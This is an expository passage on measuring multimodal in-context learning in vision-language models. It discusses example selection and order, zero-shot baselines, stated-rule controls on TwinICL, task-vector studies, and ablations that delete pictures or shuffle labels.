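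A comparison of two shot counts can be more precise than either score if the tester uses the same queries for both and compares the answers query by query. Suppose a model gets 18 of 60 queries right without examples and 26 with them. If the two tests used different queries, the standard error of this 13-point gain would be almost 9 points. If they used the same queries, and the examples corrected ten answers and spoiled two, it would be about 5.5 points.

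### Which examples, and in what order

Scores also vary with the choice of examples. InternLM-XComposer2 averaged 28.9% on operator induction with eight examples, with a spread of 19.8 points over the three runs. If the spread is a standard deviation, its best and worst runs were at least 34 points apart, so the average is a poor predictor of a fourth run's score.

Gao and colleagues report much smaller variation, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points over three runs on VQAv2. They drew new random examples for every query, so lucky and unlucky draws mostly cancelled out over a large test set. This makes the average reliable, but the choice of examples could still affect individual answers.

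Zong and colleagues also tried choosing examples by their similarity to the query. They compared images for counting and boxed text, and texts for CoBSAT, where the answer is a picture. They tested the same examples in three different orders. The table shows some of the accuracies with eight examples.

| Model and task | Random examples | Similar, closest match first | Similar, closest match last | Similar, random order |
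|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Vision, counting | 18.7 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 33.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5, counting | 53.2 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| Phi-3-Vision, boxed text | 41.5 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| SEED-LLaMA-14B, CoBSAT | 43.8 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| Emu2-Gen, CoBSAT | 20.8 | 23.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

The average gain was about three points, but the results varied widely. When the closest match came first, the peak score rose by about ten points in two of the eleven comparisons and fell in four.

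As the number of examples grew, Phi-3-Vision's counting accuracy fell less with similar examples than with random ones. Between one example and eight, it fell from 34.5% to 18.7% with random examples, but only from 42.0% to 36.5% with similar ones. On its own, the drop with random examples looks like a failure to handle long prompts. Similar scenes may have helped the model see what to count. They may also have contained the same number of objects more often, which would have made copying an answer more accurate.

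Moving the closest match from the start to the end of the examples raised Emu2-Gen's score by 15.5 points. With two examples, the same change lowered the score from 39.0% to 34.0%. When Alayrac and colleagues selected examples by similarity, they put the closest match last because language models are biased toward recent examples. For some tasks with a fixed list of answers, they also averaged the model's log-probabilities over six random orders. Averaging makes the score depend less on any one order, but a tester who wants to know how sensitive the model is to order should also report the score for each one.

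Some researchers now train a second system to choose the examples. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning*, argue that similar examples aren't always useful, and that choosing each one separately often produces several that show the same thing. Their selector picks whole sets and is rewarded when the vision-language model answers correctly. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In Context Demonstrations*, trains a selector whose choice of each example depends on those already chosen. This may be a good way to build a product, but in a test the score would depend on both the model and the selector, so a fair comparison would have to give every model an equally well-trained selector.

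### What counts as zero-shot

A few-shot gain also depends on what the zero-shot prompt contains. Flamingo's zero-shot prompts usually included two example texts. For captioning, these were two captions placed before the picture to describe.

Alayrac and colleagues justified this by explaining that finding a good written instruction, the usual alternative, means trying several on solved cases, which they didn't consider truly zero-shot. They found that a single example text made results much worse, because the model wrote something similar to it, and that adding more than two helped only slightly further. The model didn't need any example texts when it only had to rank a list of possible answers, which suggests that the texts mainly taught it the format.

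Gao and colleagues copied the two-text prompt for OpenFlamingo, and others adapted it. Here is what several works put in a "zero-shot" prompt besides the query:

| Work | Addition to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Flamingo | Two example texts without pictures, or none when ranking answers |
| OpenFlamingo | Two examples without pictures |
| *PaLM2-VAdapter* (2024) | Four questions with answers, without pictures |
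| *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface* (2023) | 4 to 32 examples without picture descriptions |
| VL-ICL Bench | A written instruction |
| *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025) | Nothing |

De-Diffusion converts each picture into text for a language model to read. Its zero-shot test, which gave no example answers, failed altogether because the language model's answers followed no set format and the scoring program required an exact match. Scores kept improving with more example answers.

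Flamingo's zero-shot prompt includes two text-only examples with answers, which probably makes its reported gains smaller than they would be from a bare prompt. On VQAv2, the largest model scored 56.3% with this prompt and 63.1% with four full examples. Some of the benefit of learning the format is therefore already in the zero-shot score and not in the gain. This is useful to a tester who wants to know what examples add beyond format, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures, because the four-shot prompt has two more texts as well as four more pictures.

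OpenFlamingo's results on VizWiz suggest how large the effect could be. Gao and colleagues' largest model scored 27.5% with the two text-only examples and 34.1% with four full examples, a gain of 6.6 points. In the late-2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, OpenFlamingo went from 8.4% to 37.0%, a gain of 28.6 points. The few-shot scores are about three points apart, so most of the difference between the gains comes from the zero-shot scores. If the later test used a bare prompt, that would explain most of the difference, though the two tests may also have differed in other ways.

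## Comparing a stated rule with shown examples

A stated-rule control, which repeats the test with the rule in the prompt, is the most direct way to check whether a model scored low on a hidden-rule task because it couldn't find the rule. If the score rises sharply, the model could already do the task and only needed to be told the rule. If the score stays low, finding the rule was probably not the main difficulty.

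### The wording of the rule

The wording of a stated rule can change the result a lot. Zong and colleagues tested five models on four of their tasks with a detailed instruction, a concise one and none at all. The wording mattered most for boxed text, where the concise version is "Answer with the text inside the red box." The detailed version gives the same rule, explains that the box marks the relevant text, and asks for an exact copy of every letter, number and symbol. The table shows each model's accuracy with no examples and with eight.

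| Model | Detailed instruction | Concise instruction | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-9B | 16.5 → 28.0 | 3.0 → 6.2 | 4.0 → 6.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 4.8 → 24.2 | 0 → 9.2 | 0 → 9.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 8.7 → 11.8 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 24.7 → 0 | 8.5 → 0 | 10.0 → 0 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

IDEFICS-9B scored 16.5% with the detailed instruction and no examples, but only 6.3% with eight examples and no instruction, so the examples couldn't replace the instruction. The examples also helped more when the instruction was included, adding 11.5 points instead of 2.3.

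Every model scored about the same with the concise instruction as with no instruction, which is puzzling because the concise version names the task as clearly as the detailed one. The detailed version must have helped in some way other than naming the task. Its request for an exact copy may have made the difference, since an answer with an extra word or a missing letter counts as wrong. The prompts without an instruction may also have contained a clue, since each item comes with a question. LLaVA-Next-7B read 10% of the boxed texts correctly with neither an instruction nor an example, which would be hard if nothing had pointed it to the text. The detailed scores are identical to those in the benchmark's main results, so the other two versions may have been run separately, with some difference in the setup.

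A tester who tried only the concise sentence might have concluded from the 3% score that IDEFICS-9B can't read boxed text. A low score with a stated rule is weak evidence of inability until the tester has tried several wordings, preferably on items outside the final test.

On the other three tasks, the instruction usually made little difference. But on operator induction with one example, InternLM-XComposer2 scored 40.0% with the detailed instruction, which lists the three possible operators. It scored 29.4% with the concise instruction and 13.3% with none. In the naming task, instructions sometimes lowered scores. With one example, IDEFICS-9B scored 37.2% without an instruction and 22.0% with the detailed one. The difference disappeared by four examples.

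### The TwinICL benchmark

VL-ICL Bench's instructions for those three tasks don't state the rule, so the results can't show how well a model would do if given the rule. Xue and colleagues compared a stated rule with shown examples on TwinICL, their set of shape puzzles.

Every puzzle has a row of shapes from a set of 12 and a hidden rule that turns the row into a short text answer. If the rule is to select the second of five shapes, the answer for "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is "heart". Of the 38 rules, seven select a shape, ten test a relation (such as whether the first and last shapes match), two count, and 19 rearrange or shorten the row. A program makes two versions of each prompt, one with the shapes' names and one with their pictures. Both versions have the same examples in the same order, the same query and the same answer, so any difference in score has to come from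 the form of the input.

Xue and colleagues tested six open models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples and no instruction. These are the average scores with 16 examples:

| Model | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.9 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 4-26B-A4B | 58.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 48.9 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 41.8 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 40.8 | 25.8 |

Every model did worse with pictures at every number of examples. With 16 examples, the difference ranged from 12 to 29 points and averaged 20. These figures are provisional, because Xue and colleagues had completed only about two-thirds of the planned runs.

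Many of the scores in these averages are close to what guessing would produce. When the rule was to check whether two particular neighbors in a seven-shape row matched, the models stayed close to 50% with both text and pictures. The difference between the two is small on those tasks only because the models failed at both.

Scores for comparing the first and last shapes are much higher, reaching about 89% for rows of five or seven, but a model can do well on this task by always giving the answer for "different". If a program picks both shapes at random from 12, they will differ 11 times out of 12. Three of the models probably gave the same answer every time, since they all scored exactly 88.7% on pictures of five-shape rows and exactly 88.0% on pictures of seven-shape rows.

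The counting tasks show that a model can have an ability and still fail to infer a rule that uses it. With text, all six models gave the number of shapes in a row correctly at least 99% of the time. They scored between 46% and 51% on another task that used the same information, where the answer was "foo" for an even number of shapes and "bar" for an odd number. The models could count and presumably knew what an even number is, but 16 examples weren't enough for them to work out the rule.

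### Four versions of the prompt

To see where the errors came from, Xue and colleagues picked five tasks on which text and picture scores differed widely. They gave the same queries in four ways to two models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Both answered without "thinking", or writing out their reasoning first. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks.

| What comes before the query | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, pictures | Qwen3.5, text | Qwen3.5, pictures |
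|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 100.0 | 81.0 | 97.6 | 45.4 |
| The rule and 16 inputs without answers | 100.0 | 65.8 | 97.0 | 54.6 |
| The rule and 16 examples | 100.0 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 70.4 |
| 16 examples | 67.8 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 38.2 |

When given the rule and text input, both models were nearly perfect, so they could apply these rules. When given the rule and a single picture, GPT-5.4 got 19% wrong and Qwen3.5 got more than half wrong. Those errors can't come from failing to learn from examples, because the prompts contained no examples.

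Adding 16 pictures without answers lowered GPT-5.4's score by 15 points, even though its prompt already stated the rule. The same addition raised Qwen3.5's score by nine points. Adding the answers to those pictures then improved both models' scores.

The bottom two rows show what it costs a model to have to find the rule, because the examples are the same and only the rule is missing. In the earlier notation, with an instruction $I$ that states the rule,

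$$\text{cost of finding the rule} = \text{accuracy}(I, S) - \text{accuracy}(S).$$

When the prompt does not state the rule and GPT-5.4 has to find it from examples, its score falls by 33.8 points on pictures (from 93.2 to 59.4) and 32.2 points on text (from 100 to 67.8). Qwen3.5's score falls by 32.2 points on pictures and 33.0 on text. On average, having to find the rule lowers scores by about the same amount in both forms. The gap between text and pictures was mostly there already when the prompt stated the rule. For GPT-5.4, it was 6.8 points with the rule and 8.4 without it, and for Qwen3.5, it was 27.4 points with the rule and 26.6 without it.

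Subtracting the bottom row from the top row shows whether a sentence stating the rule works better than 16 examples. On pictures, the sentence is ahead by 21.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 7.2 for Qwen3.5. But the two rows also differ in whether the model sees the 16 pictures and their answers, so the gap doesn't isolate how many points a model loses by having to find the rule.

Even the better subtraction can understate how much trouble a model has working out rules from pictures. If the model often misreads pictures, it would get many queries wrong even with the rule, and it can't lose those points again by missing the rule. Dividing the score without the rule by the score with it allows for this. Without the rule, Qwen3.5 kept 66% of its text score (64.8/97.8) but only 54% of its picture score (38.2/70.4), which suggests that it found rules harder to work out from pictures. The figures for GPT-5.4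 are closer, at 68% and 64%.

### What the averages hide

The cost of finding the rule varies enormously between the five tasks. These are the costs in percentage points:

| Task | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, pictures | Qwen3.5, text | Qwen3.5, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the most frequent of 11 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 52 |
| Merge identical neighbors in a row of 7 | 1 | 7 | 38 | −5 |
| Reverse a row of 7 | 0 | −8 | 5 | 0 |
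| Move the first 2 of 7 to the end | 87 | 76 | 72 | 53 |
| Select the 2nd of 5 | 73 | 80 | 49 | 61 |
| Average | 32.2 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 32.2 |

For Qwen3.5, the similar averages for text and pictures are largely a coincidence. Without the rule, it found the most frequent shape almost as well with text input, but lost 52 points with pictures. On merging identical neighbors, the large drop came with text instead. A different choice of five tasks could easily have given very different averages for text and pictures.

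When the task was to select the second of five shapes, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on pictures when given both the rule and the examples, but 20% when given only the examples, the same as picking at random. The examples were enough to identify the position, since a single row of five different shapes rules out every other one.

Other models also had trouble with the middle of a row. With 16 examples and no instruction, Gemma 4-31B correctly selected the first shape in 98.9% of pictures and the last in 99.5%, but the second in only 23.4%. With text instead of pictures, it selected the second item correctly 99.6% of the time. There is no control in which that model was told the rule, so we can't tell whether it had trouble finding the rule or finding the second shape.

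Reversing a row of seven shows the opposite pattern. On pictures, GPT-5.4 scored 96% with the examples alone, 72% with the rule alone and 88% with both. With text input, it scored 100% from the rule alone, so the lower score on pictures does not mean that the rule is hard to convey in words.

The examples may have helped with the names of the shapes. The instruction asks for lowercase shape names but doesn't list them. A model that calls an oval an "ellipse" gets the whole answer wrong, because the only alternative the scoring program accepts is "diamond" for "rhombus". The example answers show which names to use. Long answers also magnify small errors: if a model names each shape correctly 95% of the time, it will get all seven right only about 70% of the time. Listing the 12 names in the instruction would show how much of the benefit was format learning. (The drop from 96% to 88% when the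 prompt also stated the rule is only about two standard errors, so it may be chance.)

### Adding a hint, thinking or captions

A tester can tell the model that there is something to learn without stating the rule. Xue and colleagues tried a hint to learn the task from the demonstrations and "answer the final query with only the answer". They also tried switching on thinking, and adding a caption to each picture with the correct names of its shapes. None of these revealed the rule. The table shows average accuracy on the picture versions of the same five tasks, with 16 examples.

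| Added to the examples | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.4 | 38.2 |
| Hint | 73.6 | 34.2 |
| Thinking | 98.6 | 26.6 |
| Hint and thinking | 99.0 | 61.8 |
| Captions | 74.2 | 61.8 |
| Hint and captions | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| Thinking and captions | 99.8 | 80.8 |
| All three | 100.0 | 97.0 |

GPT-5.4 rose from 59.4% to 99.0% when it was given the hint and allowed to think, before any captions were added. On selecting the second shape, it rose from 20% to 100%. It could clearly find that rule from pictures, but it didn't when it had to answer immediately. That limit could still matter to someone who needs fast answers, but it is much narrower than an inability to infer rules from pictures.

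How much the hint adds to the score depends on whether the tester adds it before or after thinking. If the hint comes first, it adds 14.2 points and thinking adds another 25.4. If thinking comes first, it adds 39.2 points and the hint adds only 0.4.

Qwen3.5 did worse with the hint alone and worse still with thinking alone, but much better with both. Testing them only separately would have suggested that neither was useful. Adding captions then raised its score from 61.8% to 97.0%, so much of its remaining difficulty was in reading the pictures.

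The hint also contains a format instruction, and the scoring program counts any extra words as an error. That could explain some odd results for GPT-5.4 on text. With thinking but no hint, its score for reversing a row fell from 100% to 65%, and its score for merging neighbors fell from 99% to 52%. With both thinking and the hint, it scored 100% on both tasks. Since GPT-5.4 can surely reverse a list, it may have added explanations to its answers or been unclear about what the prompt was asking for. Reading its replies would show which.

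The stated rules complicate the comparison in a similar way, because each ends with an instruction to reply with only the shape name or names. Removing the rule therefore also removes a format instruction. Comparing the prompts that state the rule with those that contain the hint is fairer, since both include an instruction to give only the answer. The table below shows how much the score drops when the model has to find the rule itself, with and without the hint, calculated from Xue and colleagues' scores.

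| Setting | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, pictures | Qwen3.5, text | Qwen3.5, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking, no hint | 32.2 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| No thinking, hint | 15.8 | 19.6 | 32.0 | 36.2 |
| Thinking, no hint | 29.2 | −2.2 | 5.6 | 55.4 |
| Thinking, hint | 0.0 | −2.6 | 5.4 | 20.2 |

The hint alone almost halves the number of points GPT-5.4 loses when it has to find the rule itself. With both the hint and thinking, GPT-5.4 does about as well without the rule as with it. Qwen3.5 with thinking loses little on text, but it still loses 20 points on pictures with the hint and 55 without it. The losses on text and pictures are therefore not always as close as they are in the top row. This loss depends on the model and on how the tester runs it, so reports of it should state whether thinking was on and give the full instruction.

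One way to avoid the format problem is to use the same general instruction in every prompt and add the rule only in the control. *Watch and Learn* (2026) introduces a training set built partly on this principle. All 23,578 problems in the set share one instruction that doesn't mention the rule, because a stated rule would let a model solve the problem from text alone.

Another option is to have the model write down the rule before it answers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, trained models to do this and found consistent improvements. Scores were higher and more stable when the model got the rule right. In a test, a written rule would help a tester see whether a wrong answer came from a wrong rule or from misapplying the right one, but the model might write down one rule and use another.

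The TwinICL controls cover only five of the 38 tasks. Xue and colleagues chose these five for their large differences between text and pictures, so the averages may not apply to the other 33. Each score comes from 100 queries, one draw of examples and one visual style. The choice of queries alone could move a score near 50% by about 10 points in either direction. The shapes are also clean and easy to name. In photographs, objects may be harder to recognize, and some rules will be much harder to state in a sentence.

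### Whether instructions and examples have the same effect inside a model

The stated-rule control and the Bayesian account of in-context learning both treat a sentence and a set of examples as two ways of giving a model the same information. Researchers have tested this idea by examining the vectors a model computes before it answers.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, used six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving an animal's Latin name. They presented each task as an instruction, as five text examples or as five picture examples. They recorded the vector at one position near the end of the prompt, in a middle layer of the model, and inserted it into a new run whose prompt was only a picture. If the model did the task in the new run, the vector must have carried information about the task.

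Idefics2 got 1% right with no information about the task and 51% right with a vector from five text examples. Putting the same text examples directly into the prompt gave only 18%, because the model tended to describe the picture or repeat the input. Putting picture examples in the prompt gave 43%. So when the model was prompted with text examples, it had a usable representation of the task but didn't apply it to the picture. Wang and Li (2026) make a similar distinction in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* between working out the task from the examples and transferring it to the query.

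Luo and colleagues found that a vector from an instruction worked about as well as one from five text examples. Vectors from text and picture examples mostly grouped by task rather than by form. When translated into words, the vectors gave "currency" for the task of naming a country's currency and "species" for the one about Latin names. They conclude that the model represents a task similarly whether it gets an instruction, text examples or pictures.

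An instruction vector and an example vector can trigger the same task without being identical. Averaging the two improved on the example vector alone by 18%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction gives a general definition and the examples clarify the output format. Another possibility is that averaging two imperfect vectors just cancels out some of the noise.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found larger differences in text-only models. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another. For about 50 simple tasks, they identified the 20 heads that contributed most to the right answer when the model was given examples, and the 20 that contributed most when it was given an instruction. The two lists shared seven heads in models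 with 3 billion parameters, but only four in models with 8 billion. Even four is more than expected by chance, since the larger models have 1,024 heads each and two random lists of 20 would usually share none.

Davidson and colleagues also combined the outputs of each set of heads into one vector. Adding the instruction vector to a prompt without instructions or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either alone. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger signal.

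These results are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues, because different heads may process an instruction and a set of examples but produce similar vectors by the time the model answers. Davidson and colleagues found some evidence for this: the heads on both lists responded more similarly to instructions and examples in the later layers. They also acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation. Both studies used tasks that the models could already do, so they don't show what happens when a model has to learn the meaning of a made-up name.

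Replacing examples with a stated rule can change more than the information a model has about the task. Davidson and colleagues extracted useful vectors from examples even in models without instruction training, but vectors from instructions worked much better in models that had it. A model with a lot of instruction training might therefore do better with a stated rule partly because it follows instructions well, even if the examples were just as clear.

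Finding a task vector also doesn't show that the model has the whole rule. Liu and colleagues point out that finding task information inside a model doesn't show which parts of a rule the model has recovered, or whether it has added something irrelevant. A vector might encode that the answer is one shape from the row, but not which position to choose. The model would then answer in the right format but be correct only about 20% of the time.

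## Checking whether the model uses the images and answers in the examples

A tester can find out what a model uses in its demonstrations by changing one part of them and rerunning the test. Suppose a prompt contains several photographs labeled "cat" or "dog" and a new photograph to label. The table shows the main changes to make to such a prompt and how to interpret the results.

| Change to the demonstrations | What stays the same | If the score holds | If the score falls |
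|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the pictures, blank them or swap in unrelated ones | The questions and answers | The text was enough | The pictures mattered, or the odd prompt confused the model |
| Shuffle the answers | The pictures and the set of answers | The model didn't need to know which answer went with which picture | It used the pairing |
| Replace "cat" and "dog" with symbols such as "@" and "#" | The pictures and how the labels group them | The model learned the symbols from the examples | It had relied on the meaning of the words |
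| Reverse "cat" and "dog" | The pictures and both words | The model went by what it already knew | It followed the examples |

In the version with symbols, the new symbols count as the right answers. In the other versions, the original answers still do.

Testers can also leave the prompt unchanged and compare the model's score with that of a simple program. The program picks either the most common answer among the demonstrations or the answer from the demonstration most similar to the query.

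### Removing the pictures

Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, tested OpenFlamingo-9B and IDEFICS-9B on question answering and captioning. They deleted the demonstration pictures in one run and replaced them with white ones in another. In a third, they kept the demonstration pictures but removed the query's. These are some of the scores with 16 random demonstrations (COCO uses CIDEr, and the others use accuracy):

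| Model and benchmark | All pictures | Demonstration pictures deleted | Demonstration pictures blank | Query picture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 38.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, OK-VQA | 43.4 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 23.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 4.9 |
| IDEFICS, VQAv2 | 56.9 | 55.4 | 55.0 | 39.7 |
| IDEFICS, OK-VQA | 51.5 | 48.7 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| IDEFICS, COCO | 103.0 | 85.8 | 95.5 | 3.1 |

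On the question-answering benchmarks, removing the demonstration images lowered scores by at most three points, while removing the query image lowered them by 16 to 23. Chen, Han and colleagues conclude that text drives in-context learning in these models and that the demonstration images have little influence.

IDEFICS's captioning scores fit that conclusion less well. They fell by 17 points when the pictures in the demonstrations were deleted and by 7 when they were blanked. With only four demonstrations, the losses were 30 and 9 points. Both changes remove the same information, so the extra loss from deletion probably comes from the layout. A list of captions without pictures, followed by a picture without a caption, is an odd prompt for a model that learned from web pages that mix pictures and text. Blanking is the better test, although it has side effects too.

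The design of the two models may partly explain why the demonstration pictures affect them so little. In a layer called masked cross-attention, each piece of text can draw only on the last picture before it. The query's text therefore has direct access to the query's picture, but information about the demonstration pictures can reach it only through the demonstrations' own text. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-VL lacks this layer and still scored higher without the demonstration pictures. With 16 demonstrations, Chen and colleagues measured its VQAv2 score at 72.3% with the pictures and 75.9% without them.

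dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tried the same changes on seven models and three captioning benchmarks. Most models scored about the same when the demonstration pictures were black. The LLaVA models did better with captions alone, while the base version of Idefics2 dropped sharply if the pictures were missing but not if they were black. Further training to follow instructions lowered Idefics2's few-shot scores by about 20 CIDEr points. After that training, the model also paid little attention to the middle of the prompt, where most of the demonstrations are.

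They conclude that the models don't "see" the pictures in their context. But they had chosen demonstrations whose pictures resembled the query image, so a photograph of a surfer would usually come with captions about surfers. Because the retrieval system had already matched the pictures, the captions gave the model information about the query image, and it had less need to use the demonstration pictures.

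*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) used random demonstrations in its main tests of IDEFICS-9B and covered more kinds of task. On question answering, deleting the pictures or replacing them with random ones lowered the score by 1.2 to 1.5 points. On image classification, where the only text in a demonstration is a short label, deleting the pictures left the model less than half a point above its zero-shot accuracy. On captioning, the captions alone added 31 points to the zero-shot score, and the pictures added another 20. Even this early model used the demonstration pictures when the text contained little information.

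### Removing pictures from tasks that need them

In ordinary visual questions, the example images are usually irrelevant to the query. To find out whether a model *can* use example images, a tester has to remove them from a task that depends on them.

*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the TrueMICL benchmark for this purpose. It includes simplified versions of operator induction and counting from VL-ICL Bench. In another task, the model has to read the two numbers a clock's hands point to and work out which calculation to do with them. In outlier detection, the model sees a group of objects with one odd color and one odd shape, and the examples indicate which to name. The last three tasks use Sudoku grids, sequences of palindromic numbers, and film characters with invented names.

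The table shows accuracy with no demonstrations, with the text of four demonstrations, and with four complete demonstrations.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator induction | 13.7 → 18.7 → 67.3 | 6.7 → 10.3 → 16.0 |
| Clock arithmetic | 24.0 → 27.7 → 31.0 | 0.7 → 2.0 → 9.3 |
| Outlier detection | 41.3 → 46.3 → 86.7 | 50.0 → 52.7 → 59.7 |
| Counting | 34.3 → 41.7 → 86.0 | 19.0 → 23.0 → 25.0 |
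| Sudoku | 88.0 → 90.0 → 93.3 | 53.3 → 59.3 → 86.7 |
| Palindromes | 30.3 → 38.3 → 96.0 | 28.3 → 28.7 → 29.3 |
| Film characters | 23.0 → 24.3 → 83.3 | 23.7 → 27.3 → 67.7 |
| TrueMICL average | 36.4 → 41.0 → 77.7 | 26.0 → 29.1 → 42.0 |
| VQAv2, for comparison | 78.6 → 78.7 → 79.1 | 62.9 → 62.7 → 64.1 |

Deleting the demonstration images lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 37 points on TrueMICL and 0.4 points on VQAv2. Since the model and the change to the prompt were the same, the small drop on VQAv2 must come largely from the task. A tester who ran only VQAv2 might have concluded that Qwen2-VL couldn't use demonstration images at all.

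Some of the TrueMICL tasks are weaker tests than others. Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the Sudoku grids without any demonstrations, presumably because it already knew the rules. Idefics3 scored about the same on palindromes under all three conditions, which shows that the demonstrations didn't help it but not why. Deleting pictures can only take away a benefit that they provided in the first place. (The zero-shot scores on film characters are also oddly high for invented names. All three open models that Chen, Liu and colleagues tested scored between 21% and 24%, so the questions may list about four names to choose from.)

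Four examples contain enough information for most of these tasks, because with them GPT-4o went from 8% to 100% on operator induction, from 2% to 87% on clock arithmetic, and from 0% to 91% on a harder version of Sudoku. These gains show that GPT-4o needed the examples, but without a text-only run they don't show how much it used the images in them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried increasing the model's attention to the example images by training a small set of numbers that scale it, using 30 solved cases for each task. Qwen2-VL's average on TrueMICL rose from 77.7% to 83.0%, while its VQAv2 score stayed at 79.1%. Some of the improvement may come from training on the tasks, since a standard fine-tuning method also raised the average, to 80.2%.

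*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, a late-2026 paper, found that 16 demonstrations with blank pictures pushed scores on all three of its tasks below the zero-shot level. A white square with the answer "4" can mislead a model that uses the pictures, so a fall below the zero-shot level doesn't measure how much the real pictures helped.

### Shuffling the answers

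Tests with wrong answers became well known through text-only models. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the task's possible labels, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". Scores nearly always fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

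The demonstrations still helped, so Min and colleagues changed other parts of them. When the models predicted labels in the usual way, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. The models seemed to benefit mainly from seeing which labels were possible and what kind of text to expect. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports something similar for models that process audio, which still learned the answer format when the labels were shuffled.

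Random labels are sometimes right, which makes this test weaker than it looks. With two possible labels, half will be right on average. Shuffling the labels has the same problem. If a prompt has two cats and two dogs, the labels can be arranged in six ways, so a shuffle leaves them all right a sixth of the time and makes them all wrong equally often. The tester should decide how many labels will be wrong and keep that number fixed.

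Chen, Han and colleagues replaced each answer in the demonstrations with a different answer of the same kind, such as another number when the question was how many books were in the picture. With 16 demonstrations, this lowered VQAv2 scores by 1.4 points for OpenFlamingo and 0.8 for IDEFICS. Replacing the questions while keeping the answers lowered OpenFlamingo's score much more, from 53.5% to 27.9%. Both models evidently relied on the question and answer making sense together.

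IDEFICS gave a very different result on captioning. Its CIDEr score fell from 103.0 to 52.7 when the demonstrations had the wrong captions, presumably ones from other pictures. A model that did not use the demonstration pictures couldn't have distinguished mismatched captions from correct ones, so IDEFICS must have used the pairing. But it lost only 7 points when the pictures were blank. OpenFlamingo lost 2 points with the wrong captions.

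Bertini Baldassini and colleagues saw what may be the same effect. When they paired captions with random pictures, IDEFICS tended to repeat the most common phrases in the demonstrations, and this tendency grew as they added more demonstrations. The random pairs may have led the model to treat captions in the prompt as mostly unrelated to the pictures. Blank pictures give less evidence that the two are unrelated, so a tester who only blanked the pictures could miss the model's sensitivity to the pairing.

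Some newer models react much more strongly to wrong answers. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 81.1% with no demonstrations and 57.5% with 32 shuffled ones. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 63.7% and 63.4%. The small model's stability suggests that it wouldn't have learned much from correct pairings either, so it isn't a strength here.

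Training can have a similar effect. *Watch and Learn* reports that models trained to find rules from visual examples lost 33 to 52 points when the answers or pictures were shuffled, while the same model without this training lost much less. In another run, the demonstrations showed a different rule. One of the trained models often followed this wrong rule, which is good evidence that it was taking the rule from the examples.

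### Replacing the labels with symbols

Shuffling measures how much a model suffers when the pairing is wrong. Replacing the labels with symbols tests whether it can learn from a pairing that is correct but unfamiliar. Pan and colleagues combined the two tests to separate task recognition from task learning. Their text-only models had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, and they used 16 classification datasets with three kinds of prompt:

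| Condition | A positive film review in the examples | Ability it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | "positive" | Recognition and learning together |
| Random labels | "positive" or "negative", at random | Recognition |
| Abstract labels | "1" throughout this prompt | Learning |

They picked the numbers afresh for each prompt because even numbers carry associations. The models tended to connect "0" with negative reviews, for instance.

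With random labels, accuracy hardly changed as models grew or saw more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing with only eight examples. With abstract labels, small models usually did worse than with random ones, but large models improved steadily with more examples. With 32 examples, the largest models did clearly better with abstract labels than with random ones. This helps explain the earlier result of Min and colleagues, who mostly tested models with 13 billion parameters or fewer and used 16 examples.

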